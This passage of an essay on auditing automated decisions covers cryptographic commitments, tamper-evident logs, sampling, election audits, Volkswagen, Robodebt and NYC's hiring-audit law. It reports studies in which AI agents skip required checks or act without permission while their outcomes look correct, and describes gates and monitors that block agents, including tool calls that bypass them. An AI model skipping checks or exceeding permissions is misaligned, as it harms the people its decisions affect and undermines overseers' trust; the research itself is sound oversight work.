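In Kroll and colleagues' scheme, the office makes three commitments for each decision: A to the policy, B to the inputs and C to the outcome. It then proves that applying the policy in A to the inputs in B gives the outcome in C. If A is the same for every applicant, the office used the same policy for all of them. If someone challenges a decision, a court can order the office to open the commitments.

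The proof can also show that a decision has a particular property. For example, the software could decide each application again with every other recorded ethnicity and prove that the outcome never changes. This would establish rule D for each person who actually applied, while keeping the policy and inputs hidden.

### Redesigning the US visa lottery

The US State Department runs a yearly lottery for 50,000 permanent resident visas. It groups applicants by country of birth, puts each group in random order and takes winners from the top. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and winners risk reprisals at home from people who think the visas were a reward for helping the US government. The lottery for the 2012 fiscal year first produced wrong results because of programming errors.

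Publishing the source code and the list of applicants would not prove that the US diversity visa lottery was fair. Kroll and colleagues found that the software appears to take its random numbers from the operating system, so nobody could reproduce a draw. Applicants also want privacy, but if the State Department replaced their names with numbers, an official could assign a winning number to a friend after the draw.

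In outline, the redesigned lottery works like this:

1. Before anyone applies, the Department publishes a commitment to its source code and fixes a random value of its own.
2. When applications close, it publishes a commitment to all of them.
3. A public ceremony produces more random data. The Department combines this with its own value and data from the applications to make the seed.
4. The program uses the seed to order the applicants and pick the winners.
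5. The Department publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, run on the committed applications with this seed, gives the announced results.

The Department has to commit to its value before the ceremony. Otherwise, it could try many values in private until a favored applicant won. If it tried 300 values, an applicant with a 1% chance of winning on each would win at least once about 95% of the time. The Department also has to commit to the order of the applications, because it could influence the result by rearranging them after learning the seed.

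Combining random numbers from several sources protects the draw if one source is corrupt. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the machine that made the random draw, then used its output to buy winning tickets. They also suggest letting applicants contribute random numbers.

The proof cannot show that every application came from a real person. The Department could add invented applicants and give their visas to anyone it liked. Applicants could check that the commitment includes their own applications, but this would not reveal invented ones. Kroll and colleagues suggest looking for solutions in secure voting systems, which face the same problem.

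### What procedural regularity leaves open

The scheme guarantees procedural regularity, which means that the office applied the same policy to everyone, finalized that policy before it knew who the applicants were, can reproduce each decision, and did not control the random choices.

A proof that a decision followed a policy fixed in advance does not show that the policy is lawful. An office could commit to refusing everyone born in April and then prove that each refusal followed the policy, so someone still has to compare the committed code with the statute. The proof also does not show that the inputs are true, since a decision based on a forged payslip can be wrong and still have a valid proof. A rule fixed in advance can still target one person if it combines enough details, such as a postcode, gender and month of birth.

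### Proofs about learned models

The same methods can prove that a particular model produced an output. This would help an office that rents its model, because the supplier could otherwise switch to a smaller or cheaper version without anyone noticing. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists among the reasons the slow exact arithmetic that proofs require and the need to account for every intermediate value.

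Proving has become much faster. *ZKTorch* (2025) proved an output of GPT-2, an early language model, six times faster than a previous system on the same hardware. Solberg's Sable does the same for a model more than 200 times larger in less time, and Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic for an even larger model. Two other systems prove properties of the model itself. *FairZK* (2025) proves a measure of fairness, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose.

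| System | Parameters | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ZKTorch* | 117 million | One run of GPT-2 | 599 seconds |
| zkLLM, reported by Xia and colleagues | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| Sable, reported by Solberg | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve, reported by Solberg | 401 billion, 16 billion used per token | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 |
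| *FairZK* | 47 million | Fairness of the model | 343 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | Score on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

These times come from different hardware, and the proofs cover different claims. FlashProve hides the model's weights, but by default each proof checks only the one token that follows the 1,024 tokens. Sable checks the whole reply but is not zero-knowledge, and after about 20,000 proofs it would leak a secret model's weights, so it suits public models or use with a trusted auditor. The zkLLMPoT time is an estimate, made by adding up results from tests of separate operations on artificial data.

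Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a run as to compute it, and a proof covering 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. One such proof for each of 200,000 applicants would cost about $12,800 and take up about 28 terabytes. Many offices could afford this, but they would have to change the model, because Sable proves a version that uses only whole numbers. Using whole numbers also makes the model's runs exactly repeatable. This version's top-ranked next token matches the original model's at 86.3% of positions, so the office would have to test it separately.

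Checking only part of the computation is faster than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's protocol commits to all intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along a path through the network. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of a model's layers and was used on a model with 70 billion parameters, though in a single run. Sampling weakens the guarantee. If a supplier altered one of 80 layers and the proof covered eight chosen at random, the chance of catching the change would be 10%.

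For rule C, FairZK calculates its fairness measure from the weights and summary information about the inputs. The office could prove the gap in past decisions more simply, by committing to each applicant's group and decision and proving that the groups' approval rates differ by at most 5 points. Both proofs depend on the information about the applicants being true.

### A gate that checks the record first

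An office may discover that a record is incomplete only when an auditor asks for it. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a gate that looks for gaps before a decision takes effect. They developed it from their experience with AI agents that verify the identity of applicants for consumer credit. Every event carries a case number and a position in the sequence. Once the agents have reached a decision, the gate collects the events for that case and checks that:

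- no event in the sequence is missing
- the agents used an approved policy that was in force
- each tool call was within the agent's permissions
- the model received only data stripped of personal details
- the record contains the decision and the steps that led to it.

If any check fails, the case goes to a person. The software logs both refused and permitted tool calls. It records each permitted call before carrying it out, so a call interrupted by a crash still appears in the log.

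Guda and colleagues prove that the gate accepts a case exactly when it meets all five requirements. The result is limited because the gate tests the requirements more or less directly and the proof assumes that the tests are correct. The proof also assumes that every tool call passes through the controlled route. A call that bypasses this route gets no number and leaves no gap in the numbering, so the gate can accept a record that omits the call. The payment gate for rule A has the same weakness, but comparing the log with the bank's statements would expose a payment that bypassed the gate.

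*Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) sets similar conditions for partly automating a privacy audit. The system must block any use of data unless it can establish that the use is lawful, store how it established this, and record every use.

A complete record can still document a mistake. In the credit deployment, the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agents kept running it because the new policy was waiting for sign-off and the old one still counted as approved. Internal auditors noticed the problem, which the monitoring had missed. The company's earlier logs of tool calls had no case numbers, so auditors could not match them to decisions. To fix this, the company had to change and retest every tool.

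### Protecting the log from tampering

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of logs in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. The next allows people to add entries but not delete or reorder them. The third links the entries in a hash chain:

> h_n = hash(h_(n−1), entry n)

Changing entry 5 changes h₅ and every later value. At the highest level, the system also signs entries digitally, so outsiders can verify them.

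Someone who controls the whole log could still rewrite an entry and recompute the chain to hide the change, and if the office holds the signing key, it could sign the false version. Sending the latest hash to an outside body every night prevents this for all entries up to that point. It does not reveal entries that were false when they were logged or events that were never logged.

Keeping a signed hash chain needn't slow a system down much. Nian and colleagues report that one tool that checks an agent's actions and keeps such a chain added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. They also tested hiding statistical patterns in the text agents write to make up for missing logs. The patterns identified the agent behind 82% to 87% of the tokens, but they can't show whether an action followed a rule.

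### How long to keep records, and what to leave out

How long an organisation should keep records depends on the rule being checked. Guda and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. That is too short for rule A, because a payment can rely on an identity check from almost two years earlier. If applicants then have a year to complain, the office needs to keep records for about three years.

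A log that holds passport scans and payslips for three years is also a risk to the people in it. The office can log a commitment to each document and store the document elsewhere. If it later deletes the document and the random number, the hash chain remains intact and the log reveals nothing about the contents. The random number is essential here too, because without it anyone could hash all of the about 36,500 possible dates of birth in a century and find the one that matches.

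Deleting a document limits later checks, because the auditor can no longer check whether it was forged. A zero-knowledge proof made at the time of the decision remains valid after the office deletes the inputs, but it establishes only what the office chose to prove. If a court later decides that child support should not have counted toward the income limit, the old proof can't show who was wrongly refused, and the office would need the deleted payslips to find out.

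## Auditing decisions and outcomes after the fact

An auditor with complete, reliable records still has to choose which ones to examine and work out what they show about the rest. Sometimes she can examine them all, for example by running a query that counts last year's approvals for rule C. She needs a sample when checking each file takes work, for example because a caseworker has to decide the case again. If rule C limits the long-run gap, she has to treat even the full set of files as a sample.

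### From a sample to a conclusion

Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 decisions at random from each group and finds approval rates of 70% and 65%. The observed gap is 5 points, but other files would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the gap typically varies from sample to sample:

> √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, from about 0.9 to 9.1 points. It excludes zero, so the two approval rates probably differ. But it includes values on both sides of 5, so the auditor cannot tell whether the office breaks rule C.

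The verdict then depends on who has the burden of proof. The office passes if the auditor must prove a breach, since that would require the whole interval to lie above 5. It fails on the same data if it must prove compliance, which would require the whole interval to lie below 5. Whoever writes the specification should state who has the burden.

When the auditor bears the burden of proof, an audit of this size has only about a one-in-six chance of proving a breach if the true gap is 7 points. Narrowing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 4,200 decisions from each group. If the true gap is very close to 5 points, no realistic sample will show whether there was a breach.

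This interval is valid for a single audit whose sample size is fixed in advance. An auditor who keeps drawing files until the interval excludes 5 needs the wider intervals that monitors use. For a rule that allows no breaches, such as rule A, a sample of n files with no breaches gives the 3/n bound.

### Selection, missing outcomes and causes

A random sample of decisions can still mislead if some applications never reach a decision. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups start an application, and the office would approve 700 in the first group and 650 in the second. Staff then persuade 200 people in the second group to withdraw because the office would refuse them. The office approves 650 of the remaining 800, or 81%, compared with 70% of the first group, so the second group seems to do better. The auditor should therefore count every application people start, though she will still miss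 anyone who saw the form and decided not to start.

Complaints are an even less representative sample, but they can show an auditor where to look. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence from other fields. Complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections, but people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to complain about the condition of their streets.

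Wrong refusals are harder to discover than wrong approvals. A benefits office keeps paying the people it approves and can check their eligibility again, but when it refuses someone, it closes the file and may never find out that she was eligible. A model could wrongly refuse thousands of people and still have an excellent record on the payments it approved. If a lawyer or caseworker decides a sample of closed cases again, the sample should include refusals.

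A gap between two groups' approval rates also does not show what caused it. Suppose the office approves 80% of housing claims and 50% of disability claims, regardless of the applicant's group. If two-thirds of the first group's claims are for housing, its overall rate is 70%. If half of the second group's claims are for housing, its overall rate is 65%, and the five-point gap comes entirely from the mix of claims.

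The office may still be treating the groups unequally. Staff might be steering people in the second group towards disability claims, or those people might have stronger cases and deserve a higher rate. Neither possibility affects compliance with rule C, which as written limits the gap whatever its cause. The cause matters when the office decides what to change and when the auditor checks compliance with rule D.

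### Risk-limiting election audits

Some elections have audits with a much stronger guarantee. After software counts the paper ballots and reports a winner, officials read randomly chosen ballots by hand until they have strong evidence for that winner or have counted every ballot. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance that the audit fails to correct the result is no higher than a limit set in advance, called the risk limit.

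One version, ballot polling, needs only the ballots and the reported totals. The test below is BRAVO, which Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012. Suppose there are two candidates, the software reports that the winner got 60% of the vote, and the risk limit is 5%.

1. Start with T = 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random from all those cast, read it, and put it back.
3. If it is for the reported winner, multiply T by 0.60/0.50 = 1.2. If it is for the loser, multiply T by 0.40/0.50 = 0.8.
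4. If T reaches 20, accept the result. Otherwise draw another ballot.

Officials can give up on sampling at any point and count everything by hand. The hand count then replaces the software's result.

T is the probability of drawing these ballots if the winner got the reported 60% of the vote, divided by the probability of drawing them if the race was tied. If 90 of the first 150 ballots are for the winner, T is 1.2^90 × 0.8^60, or about 20.5, and the audit ends.

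The threshold of 20 comes from the risk limit, since 1/0.05 = 20. If the election was a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply T by 1.2 or by 0.8, and the average of these is 1. T then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and cannot go into debt. Her chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would let her finish with more than $1 on average, which fair bets don't allow. If the reported winner actually lost, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is lower. The chance that a wrong result stands without a full hand count is therefore at most 5%.

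The number of ballots officials need to check depends on how close the election was, and hardly at all on the number of voters. If the reported shares are right, they need to check about 150 on average when the winner has 60% of the vote, about 3,800 at 52%, and about 15,000 at 51%.

This guarantee doesn't depend on the vote-counting software. The test uses the reported 60% only to set the multipliers. If someone hacked the software and the true result was a tie, multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 would still average 1. A false report can lengthen the audit but cannot raise the risk above 5%. Ronald Rivest and John Wack called a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result.

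The audit now depends on the paper ballots being trustworthy. Officials have to keep the ballots safe, know how many are in each box, and choose which ones to check by a method nobody can predict, such as rolling dice in public. If someone swaps the ballots beforehand, the audit can confirm the wrong winner. Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audits in 2017.

### Why most automated decisions lack such a check

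Voters mark their ballots without using the counting software, so the ballots are independent evidence of what the software should have reported. A benefits office often has no such record. For example, the entry "identity verified" may come from the program under audit, in which case auditors can't use it to check whether the program was right.

Two people who read the same ballot nearly always agree on the vote, but caseworkers agree much less about who is entitled to a benefit, particularly under a standard such as "reasonable steps". If two caseworkers disagree on 10% of files, and the software disagrees with one of them on 12%, the auditor cannot tell how many of the software's decisions were wrong.

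An election audit also has only one result to confirm, while the office makes 200,000 decisions a year. Good evidence that most of them are right doesn't help a person whose application was wrongly refused. If the sample looks bad, the equivalent of a full hand count is to decide all 200,000 applications again.

Auditing Rule A is the most like auditing an election. The bank's statements list every payment, and the identity service keeps its own log. An auditor can pick payments at random from the statements and use the log to see whether each person had passed an identity check by the payment date. Neither record depends on the payment program, and the answer is usually yes or no.

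### Volkswagen's emissions software

American regulators used to test new cars in a laboratory by running them through a fixed sequence of speeds. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The emission controls worked fully during the test but much less on the road.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. The researchers put portable instruments in three cars and published their results in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

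The researchers never saw the software. They could get hold of the cars like any other driver, and the instruments measured the exhaust directly.

Their measurements showed the excess emissions but not the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014 for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and found they still exceeded the limit. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation that month, about seven years after the first affected cars went on sale.

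### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and assumed the person had earned that amount each fortnight. But benefits depended on what people actually earned each fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while claiming benefits for the other half. The yearly total is A$13,000, so the average is A$500 a fortnight. The software compares this with the reported zero and calculates a debt, although she owes nothing. People often had to find payslips several years old to dispute such debts.

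The software correctly implemented an unlawful specification, so an auditor who replayed the calculations would have found no fault. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the government started using it in July 2015 and automated much of the process in 2016.

From March 2017, a tribunal member found in individual appeals that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt could not rely on them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in April 2017 on matters such as the clarity of the letters, but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. In November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

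### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual audits of certain automated tools that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

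The main statistic is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), an employer advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

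A test based on the ratio of two rates can also give a different result from one based on their difference. Rates of 70% and 65% have a ratio of 0.93, which passes easily, even though their 5-point gap is right at the limit in rule C. Rates of 5% and 3% have a ratio of only 0.6, with a gap of 2 points.

Missing data can also change the result. Suppose another 20 people applied for the job in the example, did not state their sex, and did not advance. The ratio falls to 0.67 if all 20 were women and rises to 0.96 if all were men. Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 published audits and found that, after allowing for applicants of unknown sex or ethnicity, many tools could be breaking the four-fifths rule.

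Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted a report.

The other 253 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might use no automated tool, or might use one without giving its score more weight than any other factor, which can take the tool outside the law. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot check. The study's term for this is "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that show they comply but can't calculate the share that don't comply.

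The published results may also be unusually favourable. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. In interviews for a related study, several auditors mentioned clients who had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer in New York had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

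The state comptroller later audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached DCWP.

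DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained money, staff and a data analysis division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The added resources may improve enforcement, but more staff alone will not reveal which employers wrongly treat their tools as exempt.

### Access and independence

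The university researchers in the Volkswagen case had no access to the company's software, but Volkswagen had no say over what they published. An internal team would have had that access, but the company would have controlled what it could publish. The table compares the usual auditing arrangements.

| Auditor | Usual access | Usual threat to a good audit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Code, data and staff | Managers can limit or suppress the findings |
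| Consultant the organisation hires | Whatever the contract allows | The organisation chooses and pays the auditor |
| Regulator | Records it can demand by law | Too few staff or too little expertise |
| Journalist or researcher | Public information and their own tests | Blocked access and legal threats |

Raji and colleagues warn that an audit by a hired outsider may be no better than an internal one if the organisation being audited also decides the audit's scope and what the auditor can access. An audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, covered documents about only one of the company's assessments and did not independently test its data or models.

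Evidence from other industries supports the concern about payment. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them instead of the firms they were inspecting. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose lenient ones. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were also more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Replacing auditors regularly is not a clear solution, because a new auditor has to learn how the organisation works.

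Warning people about an inspection can also distort the result. In a study of 205 English hospitals, patients rated the wards cleaner during inspection periods. The office could likewise prepare for an announced audit by tidying its files or taking more care with the sampled cases. The auditor should therefore choose the cases herself, after the office has decided them.

Outsiders avoid many of these conflicts but may struggle to get data. They can rent a car to test more easily than they can obtain a random sample of benefits decisions. Raji and colleagues report that New York University researchers who studied Facebook's advertising received a demand to stop, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

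Auditors also disagree about whether to test a system themselves. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, prefer that the organisation run the tests and the auditor verify how it ran them. They argue that an auditor who runs the tests cannot judge her own work impartially. Most of them work for BABL AI, a company that sells such audits. They accept, however, that direct testing may better prevent rubber-stamping. For the benefits office, direct testing seems safer wherever it costs little, because an auditor who reads only the office's test reports can miss cases the office never tested.

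### Correct outcomes that hide a skipped check

An audit that checks only outcomes can miss faults in how a system reached them. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents on the airline tasks in a corrected version of τ²-bench. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and says he booked it that morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking. Some agents cancelled the flight without looking up the booking date. Because the customer was telling the truth, the database ended up correct and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

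To find such cases, the researchers took code that checks each action against the airline's policy and replayed it on the recorded runs:

1. Find an action that changed a booking.
2. Run the policy code for that action and note which facts it looks up.
3. Search the earlier part of the run for the same lookup, or another that gives the same information.
4. If there is none and the final result is correct, record a near miss.

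Six models each attempted 50 tasks four times. Near misses made up 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a booking. Some of these runs failed, so the share among successful ones would be higher. Agents most often skipped checking that a new flight was available.

The figures depend on the search code in the third step, which a language model wrote. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7%. Code from Claude Sonnet 4, which the main results use, matched the labels exactly. Code from GPT-5.1-Codex gave a rate of 17% to 20% because it often missed lookups the agent had made.

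Later work suggests that the problem is wider than airline bookings. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 runs, but broke a procedural rule in 254 of those (28%). In 164 runs the agent lacked a necessary permission, such as the patient's consent to share records. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counted individual actions instead of whole runs. In successful runs, an ordinary agent made 25% of its changes in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks without a required lookup.

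Some procedural breaches hardly matter. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), the largest category of breaches was an agent writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. An auditor therefore has to distinguish steps that protect someone from steps that only keep the process tidy.

She also has to check that the evidence concerns the right person or item. The office could mistakenly verify Ana and then pay Ben, for example. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes the same mistake when it looks up one charge and then refunds another for the same amount. The amounts match, but the agent never established that the second charge qualified for a refund.

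By looking for skipped checks, an auditor can find a weakness long before it shows up in outcomes. Suppose the office's software skips the identity check on 12% of 100,000 claims, and 100 of the claims come from impostors. If the check always catches impostors, the office pays about 12 of them. In a random sample of 300 claims, an auditor would find about 36 skipped checks but would have only a 3.5% chance of finding a paid impostor. An audit of outcomes would probably find nothing wrong until fraudsters noticed the weakness and used it more often.

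### Deterrence, remedy and irreversible harm

An audit after the fact can deter later breaches only if the expected penalty outweighs the gain. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation each day. An employer with a 5% chance of getting caught would face an expected penalty of about $27,000. Publishing a bad audit result could lead to a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more, so a cynical employer might publish nothing.

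Large fines do not guarantee deterrence. Volkswagen's cars passed the official emissions test for years before the company pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to a criminal penalty of US$2.8 billion. People who think they are following the rules have no reason to change what they are doing, so software errors need detection more than deterrence.

The time between the start of a problem and an official finding also determines how much there is to repair.

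| Case | Start | Early outside evidence | Official finding or concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | 2008 | May 2014 | September 2015 |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | March 2017 | November 2019 |
| Enforcement of Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Late 2023 | December 2025 |

In each case, more than a year passed between the early evidence and the official finding. More auditing alone would not have removed that delay, because someone with the power to stop the practice also had to act on the evidence.

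A consistent software error can be easier to remedy than scattered human ones, because an organization can run a corrected program on its stored records and list everyone the error affected. In 2020 Australia's government announced refunds of A$721 million for 470,000 debts based on a flawed automated calculation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. But such a list omits anyone missing from the records, and an employer may no longer have any file on job applicants whom a biased tool screened out.

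Refunds cannot undo every harm. Two mothers told a royal commission on Robodebt that their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. People had already breathed the exhaust from Volkswagen's cars by the time the company bought many of them back.

Election officials reduce this problem by auditing before the result becomes final, so a hand count can correct a wrong result before anyone takes office. The benefits office could similarly pick some refusals at random each day and have a caseworker decide them again before the letters go out. An applicant in the sample would get a wrong refusal corrected before it cost her any money. Other applicants would benefit only if the sample exposed a fault that the office then fixed, and a small daily sample could miss a rare fault for months.

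## Combining the checks in one system

An office that has caseworkers redo some refusals before the letters go out is combining two checks, because it uses an auditor's method at the point where a gate would act. Engineers can also connect checks more closely, so that one relies on another's results.

### A small gate around a model nobody can prove

Engineers can prove the small payment program correct once, before deployment, and let an AI agent call it, even though the agent is far too complex to verify. The same code then blocks unlawful payments at runtime.

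*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a gate for AI agents whose core functions have proofs in Lean. In one example, an agent is allowed to email the public part of a private report to Alice once. The gate blocks the full report, and it blocks a second email even if the first failed. The proofs don't cover the Python code that passes calls to the gate, and they assume the application describes each tool correctly. The gate also can't enforce a requirement that the policy's author forgot.

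Writing the rules for a gate takes work too. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a system that turns a written policy into a gate:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model translates each clause into candidate rules, using a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times, so that the system can discard rules that appear in only a minority of attempts.
3. A program compares each candidate with the descriptions of the agent's tools, and repairs or rejects rules that cannot work.
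4. The system outputs the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

At runtime, the gate applies these rules without a language model. It relies on tool results and the user's own messages, and ignores what the agent claims.

The third step proved essential. One shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer first. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers, until the customer was authenticated. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

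These checks only compare names and lists, so they can't show that a rule has the same meaning as the policy. They also examine rules one at a time, so two rules that pass can still block each other.

Before deploying a gate's rules, Yu and colleagues replay them on recorded conversations to find any that run but are wrong. One telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule blocked requests for overdue bills. On replay, it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

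The table shows τ²-bench results for an agent running on a small open-weight model. A hand-written set of reference rules, separate from the gate's own, determined what counted as a violation.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to records that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
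| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The differences in overall completion could be due to chance, but the increases in safe completion are statistically significant. However, the retail increase depends on how one reads the policy. If a customer's single "yes" can cover several announced changes, safe completion was already 47.1% without the gate, and the gain almost disappears.

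The gate reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against an assistant on the chat service Slack from 70.5% to zero, but it also cut the completion of ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. The rules allowed the assistant to use only the links, channels and people that the user had named, but ordinary requests often involved a link that a colleague had posted.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a proof about the agent's plan. A language model writes the plan in a restricted language, and a verifier tries to prove that every path through it follows the rules. During the run, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the agent can consult the plan to find a permitted alternative. On 207 tasks, the agents broke none of the specified rules, and their success rate averaged 1.7 times that of the best competing method.

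The proof in Soteria assumes that each tool returns the kind of result specified in its description. If a tool returns something else, the system aborts the run, because the proof may no longer apply.

### Testing a proof's assumptions in use

In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) apply the same idea to the physical world. Engineers write one description of what the system can observe and in what order. Software uses this description to build both the environment model for a model checker and a monitor that reports when real events depart from that model.

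*Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) tests this on a car's cruise control. The controller receives information on whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. The researchers wanted to prove that, once the controller has classified conditions as safe, it will always eventually either classify them as safe again or brake.

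The model checker searched 7,378 states in about 12 minutes when it allowed every combination of the four facts. The researchers then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. These assumptions reduced the search to 2,947 states and less than five minutes.

Assumptions can also change the result. The researchers modified the controller so that it no longer overrode the driver. The property was then false without assumptions, because a driver who kept accelerating in danger could prevent the car from ever braking. The proof succeeded once they assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe. In the simulator, a driver who broke this assumption could still crash the car, but the monitor reported the problem as soon as the driver accelerated.

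For a simulated Mars rover, the model checker ran out of memory without assumptions but finished in 51 seconds with them, after searching 10,438 states. One assumption was that the rover's camera mast opens whenever the software commands it to. The researchers made the mast fail, and the monitor raised an alarm when the software issued its next command without any report that the mast had opened.

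If an alarm during testing shows that an assumption behind the proof is false, engineers can revise the assumption, repeat the proof and test again. After deployment, the system may need to hand control to a person or a failsafe. A false assumption isn't always dangerous. For example, a driver who presses both pedals may break an assumption without doing harm, but the proof no longer covers what happens next.

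If the benefits office's monitor finds the wrong reference number in a reply from the identity service, the office should hold any payment that depends on that reply. But a monitor can test only assumptions whose failure shows in the events. If the identity service stops comparing photographs, its replies look the same as before. The office could discover this by occasionally submitting a test application with the wrong person's photograph.

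### Handing control to a simpler system

The Simplex architecture combines a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the simple controller when necessary. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of two sorting programs, one fast but unverified and the other slow but proved correct. A verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program makes a mistake or takes too long, the slow one does the sorting, so the final list is always correct.

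A moving vehicle often can't start again after a mistake, as a sorting program can, so the switch must happen while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls states where this is possible "recoverable". In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer stop in time.

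The decision module should therefore let the complex controller act only if the next state will also be recoverable. Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs this distance to stop:

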